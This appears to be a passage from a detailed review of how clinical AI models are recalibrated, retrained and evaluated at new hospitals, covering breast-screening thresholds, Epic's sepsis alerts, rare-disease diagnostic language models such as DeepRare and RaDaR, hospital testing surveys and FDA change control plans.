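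Guo and colleagues then continued the original training on local records. This needs no labels because the model learns to predict the next event, which is already in the record. After this training, an average of 128 labelled patients per task was enough to match the tree models trained on all the data. Continued pretraining also needed 60% to 90% less patient data than training a similar local model from scratch. This is good evidence that not every new hospital needs a large labelled dataset, although the researchers still repeated the unlabelled training at each site.

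The figure of 128 patients is less encouraging for rare diseases. Where possible, half of those patients had the outcome being predicted, and many hospitals don't have 64 patients with a given rare disease. The researchers also used the full validation sets to choose the probes' settings, so they used more than 128 labels in total. The labels for every task could also be extracted automatically from the records.

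The model's vocabulary is another obstacle. It contains only the 65,536 most frequent codes in the Stanford data, and the software drops all others. If a rare disease has a code outside this vocabulary, that diagnosis is missing from the model's input, and training a probe on the model's output can't restore it.

### A software update in breast screening

Breast screening provides a clearer test of recalibration. A centre in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial system that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, on 55,916 past examinations. The AUC was 0.95, but at the preset threshold Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the centre had recalled.

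A first attempt at a local threshold exposed another problem. Four of the centre's mammography machines received a software update, and each time Mia's monthly recall rate jumped, from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The updates happened on different dates and the first human reader's recall rate hardly changed, so the cause was very probably the software rather than a change in the women attending. Comparing the system's recall rate with a human reader's is a useful check for other hospitals too, because it requires no diagnoses.

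The company that makes Mia then set a separate threshold for each software version. These are the results for 45,444 women whose data it had not used to set them:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

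The new thresholds made Mia usable without retraining, but not as a replacement for the human reader. It found more of the cancers than the reader did, but still recalled more than twice as many women. Setting the thresholds also required labelled data, and the company used data from 235 women with confirmed cancer and 4,000 whose next screening, three years later, was clear. A hospital couldn't collect 235 confirmed cases of a rare disease each time a manufacturer updated its software.

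de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, later used a newer version of Mia in the centre's daily work, with 10,889 women. They paused all changes to the machines and their software for the duration. The company advised recalibrating again before the start, but the team had neither the time nor the necessary approvals, so it kept thresholds derived from the old data. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, slightly more than before. The researchers suggest that this was natural variation or the effect of another software change before the study began.

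The old threshold did little harm because staff, not Mia, decided which women to recall. When Mia flagged a woman whom the human readers had cleared, the staff looked at her images again. They did this 1,345 times, usually in 30 seconds or less. They recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had a cancer that routine reading had missed. If Mia's flags had led automatically to recall, all 1,345 would have gone for further tests. The biggest technical failure was a coding error in older hospital software, which kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia.

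### Setting a threshold without diagnoses

Screening services can't pause software updates indefinitely, and it is hard for developers to prepare their AI for every version. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* found that only 712 of about 40,000 mammography examinations in one collection came from the software version that the Aberdeen machines used before the update, and 1,015 from the version after it. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven other settings, including X-ray exposure and how firmly the machine compresses the breast. These affected radiologists' readings as well as the AI's, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.

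The label-free score matching of Roschewitz and colleagues suits a software update, because much the same population attends before and after it. They simulated an update by sharpening the images, and the method quickly restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. It needs data from roughly 250 women, who would have attended the Aberdeen centre within about half a week. However, a real update may change more than the sharpness of the images. The team also included researchers from the company behind Mia.

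In London, Kelly and colleagues reset the threshold of Google's system mainly by looking at how many women it recalled. This method also requires no diagnoses, but it controls only the number of alarms. To check whether the system still detects cancers, the hospital has to wait for cancer cases, which are few. After the change, the London sites screened about 1,400 women a week and detected cancer in about 11 of them. One more missed cancer would change the week's measured sensitivity by nine percentage points. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week and concluded that drift is hard to detect in screening.

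### A sepsis alert before and after local training

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and fast treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis warning model that applied the same fixed formula everywhere. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside evaluation at a large academic centre, where the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

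*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. Recalibration can't make a model with an AUC near 0.5 useful. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models, for sepsis and other outcomes, generally did worse in outside evaluations than in the company's own.

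According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a widely used sepsis alert had to be shut down during the COVID-19 pandemic because it couldn't adapt to the change in patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a gradient-boosted tree model trained on each hospital's own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. At each site, the researchers chose the threshold that detected 60% of the patients who developed sepsis.

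| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at 60% sensitivity only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Local training may not explain all of the improvement, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of how it had built the first one. Every site trained the second version locally, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well it would have worked without local training.

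Hospitals still needed their own thresholds after local training. In Michigan, the model missed 40% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37. Adjusting the threshold also couldn't make the model equally accurate at every site. With sensitivity fixed at 60%, it raised a false alarm for 17% of patients without sepsis in Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. With MetroHealth's specificity, about 39% of the patients flagged in Michigan would have had sepsis, instead of 13%.

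Differences between patients probably explain much of this gap. The model did worst at the two systems that consisted only of large referral centres, where more of the sepsis began after admission. Such cases are more complex and harder to predict. Since Michigan had already trained the model on its own patients, retraining it on similar data would probably not close the gap.

The last row of the table shows a limitation that neither training nor recalibration can fix. In the first hour of care, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. The model detected 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases. Getting laboratory results faster might help the excluded patients more than improving the model would.

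Even the improved version produced many alerts, because it recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced their number but didn't make them more accurate.

### Results pooled across countries

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) pooled 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of AI tools that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. Overall, the tools were right in 81.7% of cases and human practitioners in 77.8%, but the tools' lead depended on where they were evaluated.

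| Place of evaluation | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| A different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The first difference was statistically significant and the second was not. This fits the critics' claim that models perform worse away from where they were developed. But Chen and colleagues sorted the studies by location and did not measure how closely the patients resembled those in the training data. A hospital across town from the developer could count as local even if it had a new scanner, while a hospital abroad would not, even if it had the same scanner as the developer and similar patients.

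The two rows also come from different studies of different tools and diseases, so the drop from 82.9% to 74.1% does not measure how much worse any one tool did abroad. Some of the drop may be because researchers tested different kinds of tools abroad, or because the cases were harder.

The lack of a significant difference abroad doesn't prove that the tools were as good as the doctors. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was right in 76.7% of cases and practitioners in 82.2%, a 5.5-point gap that was also not significant. Only about eight studies came from these countries, too few to detect even a sizeable disadvantage. The review also excluded 339 of 510 eligible studies because they lacked data on performance or patients.

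The pooled result gives a hospital abroad good reason to test a tool before relying on it. The hospital can't tell from that result whether it needs a new threshold, retraining or a different tool, because Chen and colleagues compared accuracy, which combines the effects of a poor threshold and a poor ranking. The Aberdeen and sepsis evaluations are more useful because they report both the AUC and the error rates at a threshold. In Aberdeen the AUC was high but the threshold was wrong, so recalibration produced most of the improvement. The first sepsis model often ranked patients poorly, and only a different model could improve the ranking.

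### When a model changes its own labels

Automatic labels reduce the work of retraining a model, but once the model is in use, its alerts can influence those labels. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the record showed worsening organ function around the time doctors suspected an infection. They counted an infection as suspected if doctors had ordered a culture, which tests for microbes, and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, which can affect whether the patient is labeled as having sepsis.

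Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. Doctors respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics for 30 of the other 80, and 10 of those 30 have organ failure from another cause. The records now count those 10 as sepsis cases too, so 30% of the model's flags appear correct instead of 20%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the next version will learn that similar patients have sepsis and flag more of them.

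Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely because the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version, and the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when they switched to the new one. But this argument only covers the switch. If the old alerts had already raised the number of recorded cases, the rate would have stayed the same under the new model. The new model may even have learned from those cases, since each site trained it on past patients.

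The opposite error occurs when an alert leads to treatment that works. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients with a 40% risk of death, and the extra care they receive cuts deaths from 40 to 20. A model retrained on these records learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If that is below the alert threshold, the hospital stops giving them the extra care, and deaths rise again. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the risks of continual updating. Their results avoid the problem because their model ran only on past records and no doctor saw its predictions.

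Recording every alert and what the staff did in response would only partly solve the problem, because the hospital still wouldn't know what would have happened to the treated patients without the alert. The cleanest labels come from a silent trial, in which the model runs on new patients but the staff don't see its output. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) recommend silent trials for checking accuracy and technical reliability before a tool goes into use, but note that they can't show how the tool would change doctors' decisions.

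It is harder to test a tool silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, once staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both sepsis models silently side by side, but the hospitals were already using the alerts to care for patients.

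## Diagnosing rare diseases: fine-tuned models, retrieval and a randomised trial

A hospital can't train a diagnostic model on five cases of a rare disease, but it may be able to use existing descriptions of the disease instead. Doctors have described thousands of rare diseases in databases and case reports. Developers can let software look up these descriptions when it analyses a patient's case, or turn them into training data for a language model that reads clinical notes.

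*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which relies on retrieval. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, a model fine-tuned on hospital records and medical texts, with a retrieval step added afterwards. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, the newest of these systems. Most of RaDaR's training cases describe invented patients.

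| System | Starting model | Training on rare diseases | Real patients it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRare | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | None | 67,795 past cases, which it searches |
| RareSeek-R1 | A DeepSeek-R1 version with 70 billion weights | PEFT on 149,341 texts | 48,852 hospital records and 30,101 case reports |
| RaDaR | A DeepSeek-R1 version with 32 billion weights | Fine-tuning on 153,836 cases | 49,170 case reports |

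DeepRare avoids training but still uses labelled data. Each past case in its bank comes with a diagnosis, and the bank holds more real cases than Chen and colleagues used to train RaDaR.

### Looking up the diagnosis

In DeepRare, a general language model directs more than 40 tools. The software first converts a patient's notes into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 signs and symptoms. It then searches medical databases, the web and the case bank for matches, and runs older diagnostic programs on the same terms. The language model drafts a list of diseases, looks up each one, removes those that don't fit and ranks the rest, with links to the evidence. If no diseases remain, the system starts again and searches more deeply.

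Like other retrieval systems, DeepRare can use new knowledge without retraining. This matters because researchers identify 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year.

DeepRare's average Recall@1 across seven datasets was 57.18%, compared with 33.39% for the next-best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This average gives a dataset of 40 cases the same weight as one of 2,283. Weighted by number of cases, DeepRare's score is about 44% and its lead falls from 24 percentage points to about 15. The weighted lead is uncertain because the paper lists identical scores for Claude and another model on the largest dataset at all three cut-offs, which looks like a copying error.

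DeepRare did best on cases that scientists or patients had submitted to public collections, where its Recall@1 reached 72.6%, and worst on 1,875 hospital records from Boston, at 29.2%. Submitted cases tend to be better documented than everyday records. Some test cases came from published papers. Zhao and colleagues removed identical cases from the case bank, but DeepRare also searches PubMed and the web, where it might still find a published case with its diagnosis. The Boston score may be too low, because GPT-4o picked out the rare-disease patients from their diagnosis codes and some of the reference diagnoses may therefore be wrong.

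Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, DeepRare's Recall@1 was 64.4% and the doctors averaged 54.6%. The doctors could use search engines but not AI. DeepRare and the doctors worked only from HPO terms that software had extracted from outpatient notes, and the hospital's test patients averaged four terms each. A specialist would normally examine the patient and order tests, so the comparison mostly measures how well each side can diagnose from a short list of symptoms. The case bank included 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital.

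Adding the patient's sequencing results raised DeepRare's Recall@1 from 39.9% to 69.1% at Xinhua and from 33.3% to 63.6% at a children's hospital in Hunan. Exomiser, an older program that ranks genetic variants by how well they explain the symptoms, scored 55.9% and 58.0% by itself at the two hospitals. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, and at the Hunan hospital DeepRare diagnosed only nine more of the 162 patients than Exomiser did alone.

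Lack of knowledge seems to cause few of DeepRare's mistakes. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from its top five. In 41% of them, DeepRare had given too much weight to nonspecific findings or too little to distinctive ones. In another 38.5%, it had chosen a disease that can't be told apart from the right one by symptoms alone. Only 2.5% involved a factual error in the reasoning. Giving DeepRare more documents would therefore fix few of these cases, but a genetic test could identify the right disease in many of those where the symptoms match.

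In a separate check of 180 cases, specialists judged 95.4% of DeepRare's references to be reliable and relevant to its diagnosis. The paper's abstract presents this as agreement with the system's reasoning, but a reference can be relevant to a wrong diagnosis. DeepRare needed no training, but the two checks took 1,140 reviews because three specialists reviewed every case.

### Fine-tuning on hospital records

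Yang and colleagues used PEFT to train RareSeek-R1 in stages. They first trained it on about 500 million tokens of text about rare diseases, including hospital records, guidelines, case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. They then trained it on 17,477 examples of step-by-step diagnostic reasoning. Finally, they connected it to a database that links genetic variants, genes, symptoms and diseases. Looking up information in this database helped most when a patient's record came with genetic results.

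On 4,306 records from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, RareSeek-R1's Recall@1 was 68.4%. The best model without specialist training, OpenAI's o1, scored 48.7%. On 283 records from other hospitals, RareSeek-R1 scored 71.9%, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5, a general model from 2025. RareSeek-R1's slightly higher score at the other hospitals may be due to chance or easier cases, but there was no sign of the drop that the critics predict, even though nobody had retrained the model for those hospitals.

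Yang and colleagues applied the same two training stages to several other language models and compared each model before and after, to see how much the training itself contributed.

| Test data | Average gain from training on texts | Further gain from training on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the training hospitals | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Records from other hospitals | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| RareBench, a set of symptom lists | 4.4% | 3.9% |

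About four-fifths of the gain carried over to other hospitals, but less than half to symptom lists. This is good evidence that PEFT can teach a model something useful about rare diseases, because each model was compared with itself before fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have done better.

Zhao and colleagues found that medical language models did worse than general ones, which might seem to contradict this, but the difference may come from model size. Their medical models had 8 and 14 billion weights, while one of the general models had 671 billion.

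RareSeek-R1 depended on 48,852 records with a definite diagnosis, which few hospitals could assemble. It also did much worse on some groups of diseases. For rare immune diseases, its Recall@1 was only 28.6%.

### Patients written from disease descriptions

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the need for real patients. Case reports cluster around the better-known rare diseases, so they generated additional cases from Orphanet, a database in which experts list each disease's symptoms and how often they occur. For each disease, their software made up to 30 different symptom lists, as follows:

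1. Choose up to three of the disease's common symptoms as the core of the case.
2. Add other symptoms at random, so that those that occur more often in the disease are more likely to appear.
3. Replace up to three symptoms with vaguer terms, because real notes are often imprecise.
4. Swap in a few symptoms from diseases that are easy to confuse with this one.
5. If the list is long, sometimes drop a fifth or half of the symptoms, because real notes are often incomplete.

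GPT-4o then turned each list into a clinical note. It wrote the first draft without being given the name of the disease, so that it wouldn't produce a textbook case. It was then given the name and corrected anything implausible.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning from each real or synthetic case to a diagnosis. If its first answer was wrong, the researchers gave it the correct diagnosis and prompted it again. They kept the reasoning that led to the correct disease and trained RaDaR to reproduce it. In a second round of training, they used 14,250 pairs of RaDaR's answers, one right and one wrong in each pair, to make it more likely to produce the right ones.

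With this method, experts describe a disease once instead of labelling patients one by one. But the synthetic patients can vary only in ways that the description and the language model allow. An unrecorded mild form of a disease probably won't appear in the training data.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor the model's documentation, in the copy hosted as FriendliAI's *RaDaR 32B*, specifies whether all of RaDaR's weights were trained or LoRA was used. The size of the released file, 65.5 gigabytes, can't be used to tell, because merging a LoRA adapter into a model doesn't change the model's size. Someone could find out by subtracting the starting model's weights from RaDaR's. If LoRA was used, the difference in each matrix would have low rank, apart from rounding errors. Until someone does this, RaDaR's results are evidence about fine-tuning in general, not about LoRA.

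### How much the synthetic cases help

To measure the value of the synthetic cases, Chen and colleagues trained smaller models, with 14 billion weights, on different data. Recall@5 was 37.58% after training on real cases only and 39.08% on synthetic cases only.

This doesn't mean that a synthetic case is worth as much as a real one, because the full training set contained about twice as many synthetic cases as real ones. The researchers also built the test set from up to three cases of each disease, which favours a model that has seen many diseases over one that has seen many patients with the more common ones.

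Adding synthetic cases to the real ones helped most for diseases with no real case in the training data, where it raised Recall@5 by 7.31 percentage points. Real case reports covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and synthetic cases increased this to 32.84%. The critics are right that these diseases lack labelled patients, but developers can partly make up for this with written knowledge.

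More synthetic cases brought steadily smaller returns. Between 1 and 30 cases per disease, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of cases to the power of 0.082, so doubling the number of cases improves accuracy by about 6% in relative terms. If the trend continued, going from 30 to 60 cases per disease would raise a score of 39% to about 41%. On records from outside hospitals, the exponent was 0.056, so doubling would add about 4%.

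Nearly 2,000 rare diseases, the ones doctors know least about, are missing from RaDaR's training data because nobody has recorded their symptoms in a form the software can use. The synthetic-only model still improved on such diseases, perhaps because it had learned to reason about rare diseases generally. But its scores for them were lower, so they benefit least from this method.

Chen and colleagues tested the full model on 334 patients from four hospitals without retraining it for any hospital. Recall@5 ranged from 84.07% at Xijing Hospital in Xi'an to 48.08% at a women's and children's hospital in Singapore. The hospitals treat different patients and diseases, which may explain much of the range.

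On the 211 patients from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, RaDaR scored 66.92%, while gpt-oss-120b, a general model with nearly four times as many weights, scored 62.13%. The lead is modest, but a hospital can more easily run a smaller model on its own computers, where patient records can stay private.

### What gets lost between the notes and the symptom list

Older diagnostic programs need a list of symptoms, and software often makes mistakes when it extracts one from clinical notes. Wu (2025) reports that physicians checked existing rare-disease labels in a collection of American hospital notes and found that the labels were often based on misread abbreviations. For example, "NPH" was labelled as normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, when it referred to a type of insulin. A test that used these labels would mark some correct answers as wrong.

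Even accurate extraction loses information, because HPO covers signs and symptoms, while a diagnosis may also depend on how the patient responded to a drug or which treatments they had. DeepRare also discards any phrase that doesn't closely match an HPO term. When Yang and colleagues gave RareSeek-R1 only the extracted symptoms instead of the full notes, its Recall@1 fell from 68.4% to 19.2%.

Irrelevant symptoms also lower Exomiser's recall. Yang and colleagues studied 263 patients whose notes mentioned more than four symptoms typical of their disease. Exomiser's Recall@5 was 13.4% with all the extracted symptoms and 42.7% with only the typical ones. A clinic couldn't filter symptoms this way without already knowing the diagnosis, but the experiment shows that poor input accounts for much of Exomiser's low score on hospital records.

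The older programs have been hard to beat on carefully prepared symptom lists. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found that language models were still less accurate than traditional tools. Chen and colleagues later tested RaDaR on cases from the same research group, and its Recall@5 of 48.17% was the highest of the systems they compared. But LIRICAL, an older program that calculates how strongly each symptom supports each disease, still had the best Recall@1 on RareBench.

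### RaDaR against DeepRare

Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR, a fine-tuned model, beat the retrieval-based DeepRare by 34.69, 35.43 and 21.11 percentage points at three Chinese hospitals. RaDaR had the full clinical notes, while DeepRare worked from symptoms extracted from them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested RaDaR with symptoms only, which allows a fairer comparison. Subtracting each reported lead from RaDaR's full-notes score gives DeepRare's score:

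| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, symptoms only | DeepRare, symptoms only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.92% | 35.07% | 32.23% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.57% | 28.57% | 37.14% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.07% | 55.56% | 62.96% |

The calculated scores correspond to whole numbers of patients (68, 13 and 17), so the subtraction is probably right. Given only symptoms, RaDaR did slightly better at Peking Union and DeepRare did better at the other two hospitals. Across all three, RaDaR found the right disease for 99 of 273 patients and DeepRare for 98.

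Almost all of RaDaR's advantage therefore came from its input. When both systems had only symptoms, its lead at Peking Union shrank from 34.69 points to 2.84, and RaDaR fell behind at the other hospitals.

This comparison of the two methods is still imperfect. Chen and colleagues had to run DeepRare without one of its diagnostic programs and with a smaller case bank, so the complete system might have done better. RaDaR was trained on written cases, which may put it at a disadvantage with bare lists. The most useful test would give both systems the full notes, which is possible because DeepRare can keep the original text alongside the extracted terms. Until then, a hospital choosing between these systems has better evidence for using full notes than for preferring fine-tuning to retrieval.

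DeepRare also took five to ten minutes per case in these tests. That would rarely matter for a patient who has waited years for a diagnosis, but checking every patient's record would be slow.

### A trial with 84 doctors

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues recruited 84 doctors from 28 hospitals for a randomised trial. The doctors worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology, and half of those who finished had four years' experience or less. Each doctor received five real cases from Peking Union and tried to diagnose them, first unaided and then with either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR. The doctors without RaDaR weren't allowed to use any other language model.

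| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.50% | 13.33% |
| Correct with help | 28.00% | 49.44% |
| Average time per case | 3.69 minutes | 3.82 minutes |

RaDaR raised doctors' accuracy by 21.44 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 11.20 to 31.68), or about one more case solved in every five. Answers closely related to the right disease also counted as correct, but the reviewers who scored them didn't know which doctors had used RaDaR.

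The analysis excluded eight doctors who dropped out. If each group started with 42 doctors, as planned, six of the eight were in the RaDaR group. Excluding them might have inflated RaDaR's result if they had found it unhelpful. But even if all six had scored zero and the two in the other group had solved every case, the averages would have been about 42% in the RaDaR group and 31% in the other.

The trial used only 50 cases from one hospital, so the result could differ with other patients. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it treats the doctors as a sample but the cases as fixed.

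The trial also can't show whether fine-tuning was necessary. A general model might have helped almost as much, since gpt-oss-120b came within five points of RaDaR at the same hospital. To find out, researchers would have to give one group of doctors RaDaR and another a general model.

### More confident mistakes

After each case, the doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Doctors with RaDaR gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 65.9% of their wrong answers, compared with 27.1% for doctors without it. With five cases per doctor, those percentages correspond to 60 of 91 wrong answers with RaDaR and 39 of 144 without.

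Confident mistakes rose from 20% to 33% of all cases, even though there were fewer mistakes overall. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one or start the wrong treatment, so the increase could offset some of the benefit.

Chen and colleagues also report that RaDaR made the doctors' confidence less well calibrated, but their evidence for this is weaker. They measured the gap between each doctor's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, scored as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average gap was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without it.

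However, this measure also penalises doctors who judge their own accuracy correctly. Suppose a group is right 49% of the time, and every doctor in it reports 49% confidence. The gap is 0.51 for each correct answer and 0.49 for each wrong one, or 0.50 on average. For a group that is right 28% of the time and reports 28% confidence, the average gap is 0.40. Two groups whose confidence matched their accuracy would therefore differ by about as much as the groups in the trial did.

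A confident answer may have been about as reliable with RaDaR as without it. Doctors with RaDaR gave 89 correct answers and made 60 confident mistakes, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Doctors without it gave 56 correct answers and made 39 confident mistakes, or about 1.4 to 1. Confidence in correct answers was similarly high in both groups, so RaDaR seems to have made doctors confident more often without making their confidence much less reliable. Hospitals would still have to deal with the larger number of confident mistakes, for example by requiring a confirming test before treatment.

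### From test cases to patients

Chen and colleagues used past records to estimate how much sooner RaDaR might have suggested the right disease. For each of 113 patients, they ran RaDaR on the record as it stood at each visit and looked for the first visit at which it listed the right disease. They compared this with the first visit at which the patient's doctors recorded a suspicion of the disease or ordered a specific test for it. RaDaR listed the disease earlier than the doctors for 69 patients, at the same visit as the doctors for 29, and missed it for the other 15.

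One patient had lived for 16 years with overgrown fatty tissue on the left side of the body, and genetic blood tests had found nothing. RaDaR suggested a disorder caused by mutations in the gene PIK3CA at the first visit, but the doctors considered it only at the fourth. The mutation was in the affected tissue, where blood tests often miss it. A biopsy later confirmed the diagnosis.

RaDaR's lead averaged 1.87 months across all 113 patients. The patients had waited an average of 46 months from their first symptoms until a doctor suspected the disease, so the potential saving was about 4% of the wait. Forty of those months had passed before they reached the hospital that made the diagnosis. RaDaR might save more time at the clinics that see patients first, but those clinics often have fewer test results for it to use.

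The comparison also favours RaDaR, which could list up to ten diseases at every visit. The researchers didn't count the tests doctors would have ordered to follow up wrong suggestions, or the cost and worry of those tests.

The randomised trial has a similar gap, because every case came from a patient with a confirmed rare disease and the doctors knew the trial was about rare diseases. In an ordinary clinic, most patients have common conditions. Suppose a clinic uses RaDaR for 1,000 puzzling patients, of whom 50 have a rare disease. If its top five suggestions include the right disease for two-thirds of those 50, it could help about 33 people. The other 950 patients would also get lists of possible diseases, and the trial does not show how often those lists would lead to needless tests or a wrong diagnosis.

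The case notes also came from a leading hospital, and the researchers cut them off just before the diagnosis or the decisive test. By then, doctors had already asked many of the right questions and ordered many useful tests, whereas a family doctor seeing the patient for the first time has to decide which questions to ask.

No patient's care changed during the trial, so it can't show whether RaDaR leads to earlier treatment or better health. To measure that, researchers would have to randomise doctors or clinics in routine care and follow every patient on whom doctors used the model, including those who turn out not to have a rare disease. Chen and colleagues expect that such a trial could take years, because few patients are eligible and each diagnosis takes a long time.

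## What updating a clinical model requires: surveys and rules

Many US hospitals don't yet test the models they already use, whereas the critics assume that someone retrains a model after every shift in the data. Nong and colleagues analysed a national hospital survey for a 2025 article in *Health Affairs*. According to the University of Minnesota, they found that 61% of hospitals had checked their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning errors that affect some groups of patients more than others.

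Testing has since become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share testing for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored models after putting them into use. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a check counts the same however many patients it covered.

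Local testing also depends on money. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to larger health systems or had built their own tools. Small independent hospitals are more likely to buy a finished product, and their patients may differ most from those whose data the developer used.

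*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that about half of the hospitals that used AI in 2025 said they had developed some of it themselves. The researchers think most of this work is modifying commercial models, for example by rewriting prompts, so the figure doesn't imply that half of these hospitals could fit a LoRA adapter. Hospitals in a health system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have developed predictive AI, after the researchers adjusted for size and other differences.

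### The work behind a check

Good figures for the full cost of updating one model at one site are scarce, but Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, give some idea of the work that monitoring alone takes. They ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images at two British hospital trusts. Their service tracks whether incoming images look unusual, how often each tool reports each finding, and how often human readers accept the tool's output, none of which requires a diagnosis.

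The plan called for 400 X-rays from each of several groups, such as patients under 60 and those aged 60 or over, so each trust needed at least 800. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays apiece over three months, for 720 readings per trust. At one trust, the researchers lost the results of two of the three checks because they tried to extract their data after the system's 30-day storage limit.

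At one trust, the readers accepted the tools' output increasingly often as the study went on. Luis and colleagues suspect that the readers had started to trust the tools too easily. A hospital that measured quality by agreement could mistake the rise in acceptance for an improvement. The team includes staff of Newton's Tree, the company behind the service.

All this work provides only a warning system. Estimating accuracy would also require expert labels. Yousef and colleagues say that annotating slides to develop a pathology model can take weeks or months, though this is a general observation, not a measurement. The breast-screening team in Aberdeen had neither the time nor the approvals to reset a few thresholds before its study began.

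### Planned changes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device as it is at the time of review. If the manufacturer later makes a significant change, it generally has to resubmit the device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer can avoid resubmitting for planned changes by describing them in a predetermined change control plan in its first application, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

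FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, and FDA's 2025 version keeps them:

1. A description of each planned change, including whether it will apply everywhere or only at some sites.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with the pass mark set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

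A manufacturer can make two kinds of update without a new submission. The first is a change that couldn't significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which the manufacturer only has to document internally. The second is a significant change that the plan lists and the manufacturer carries out exactly as the protocol describes.

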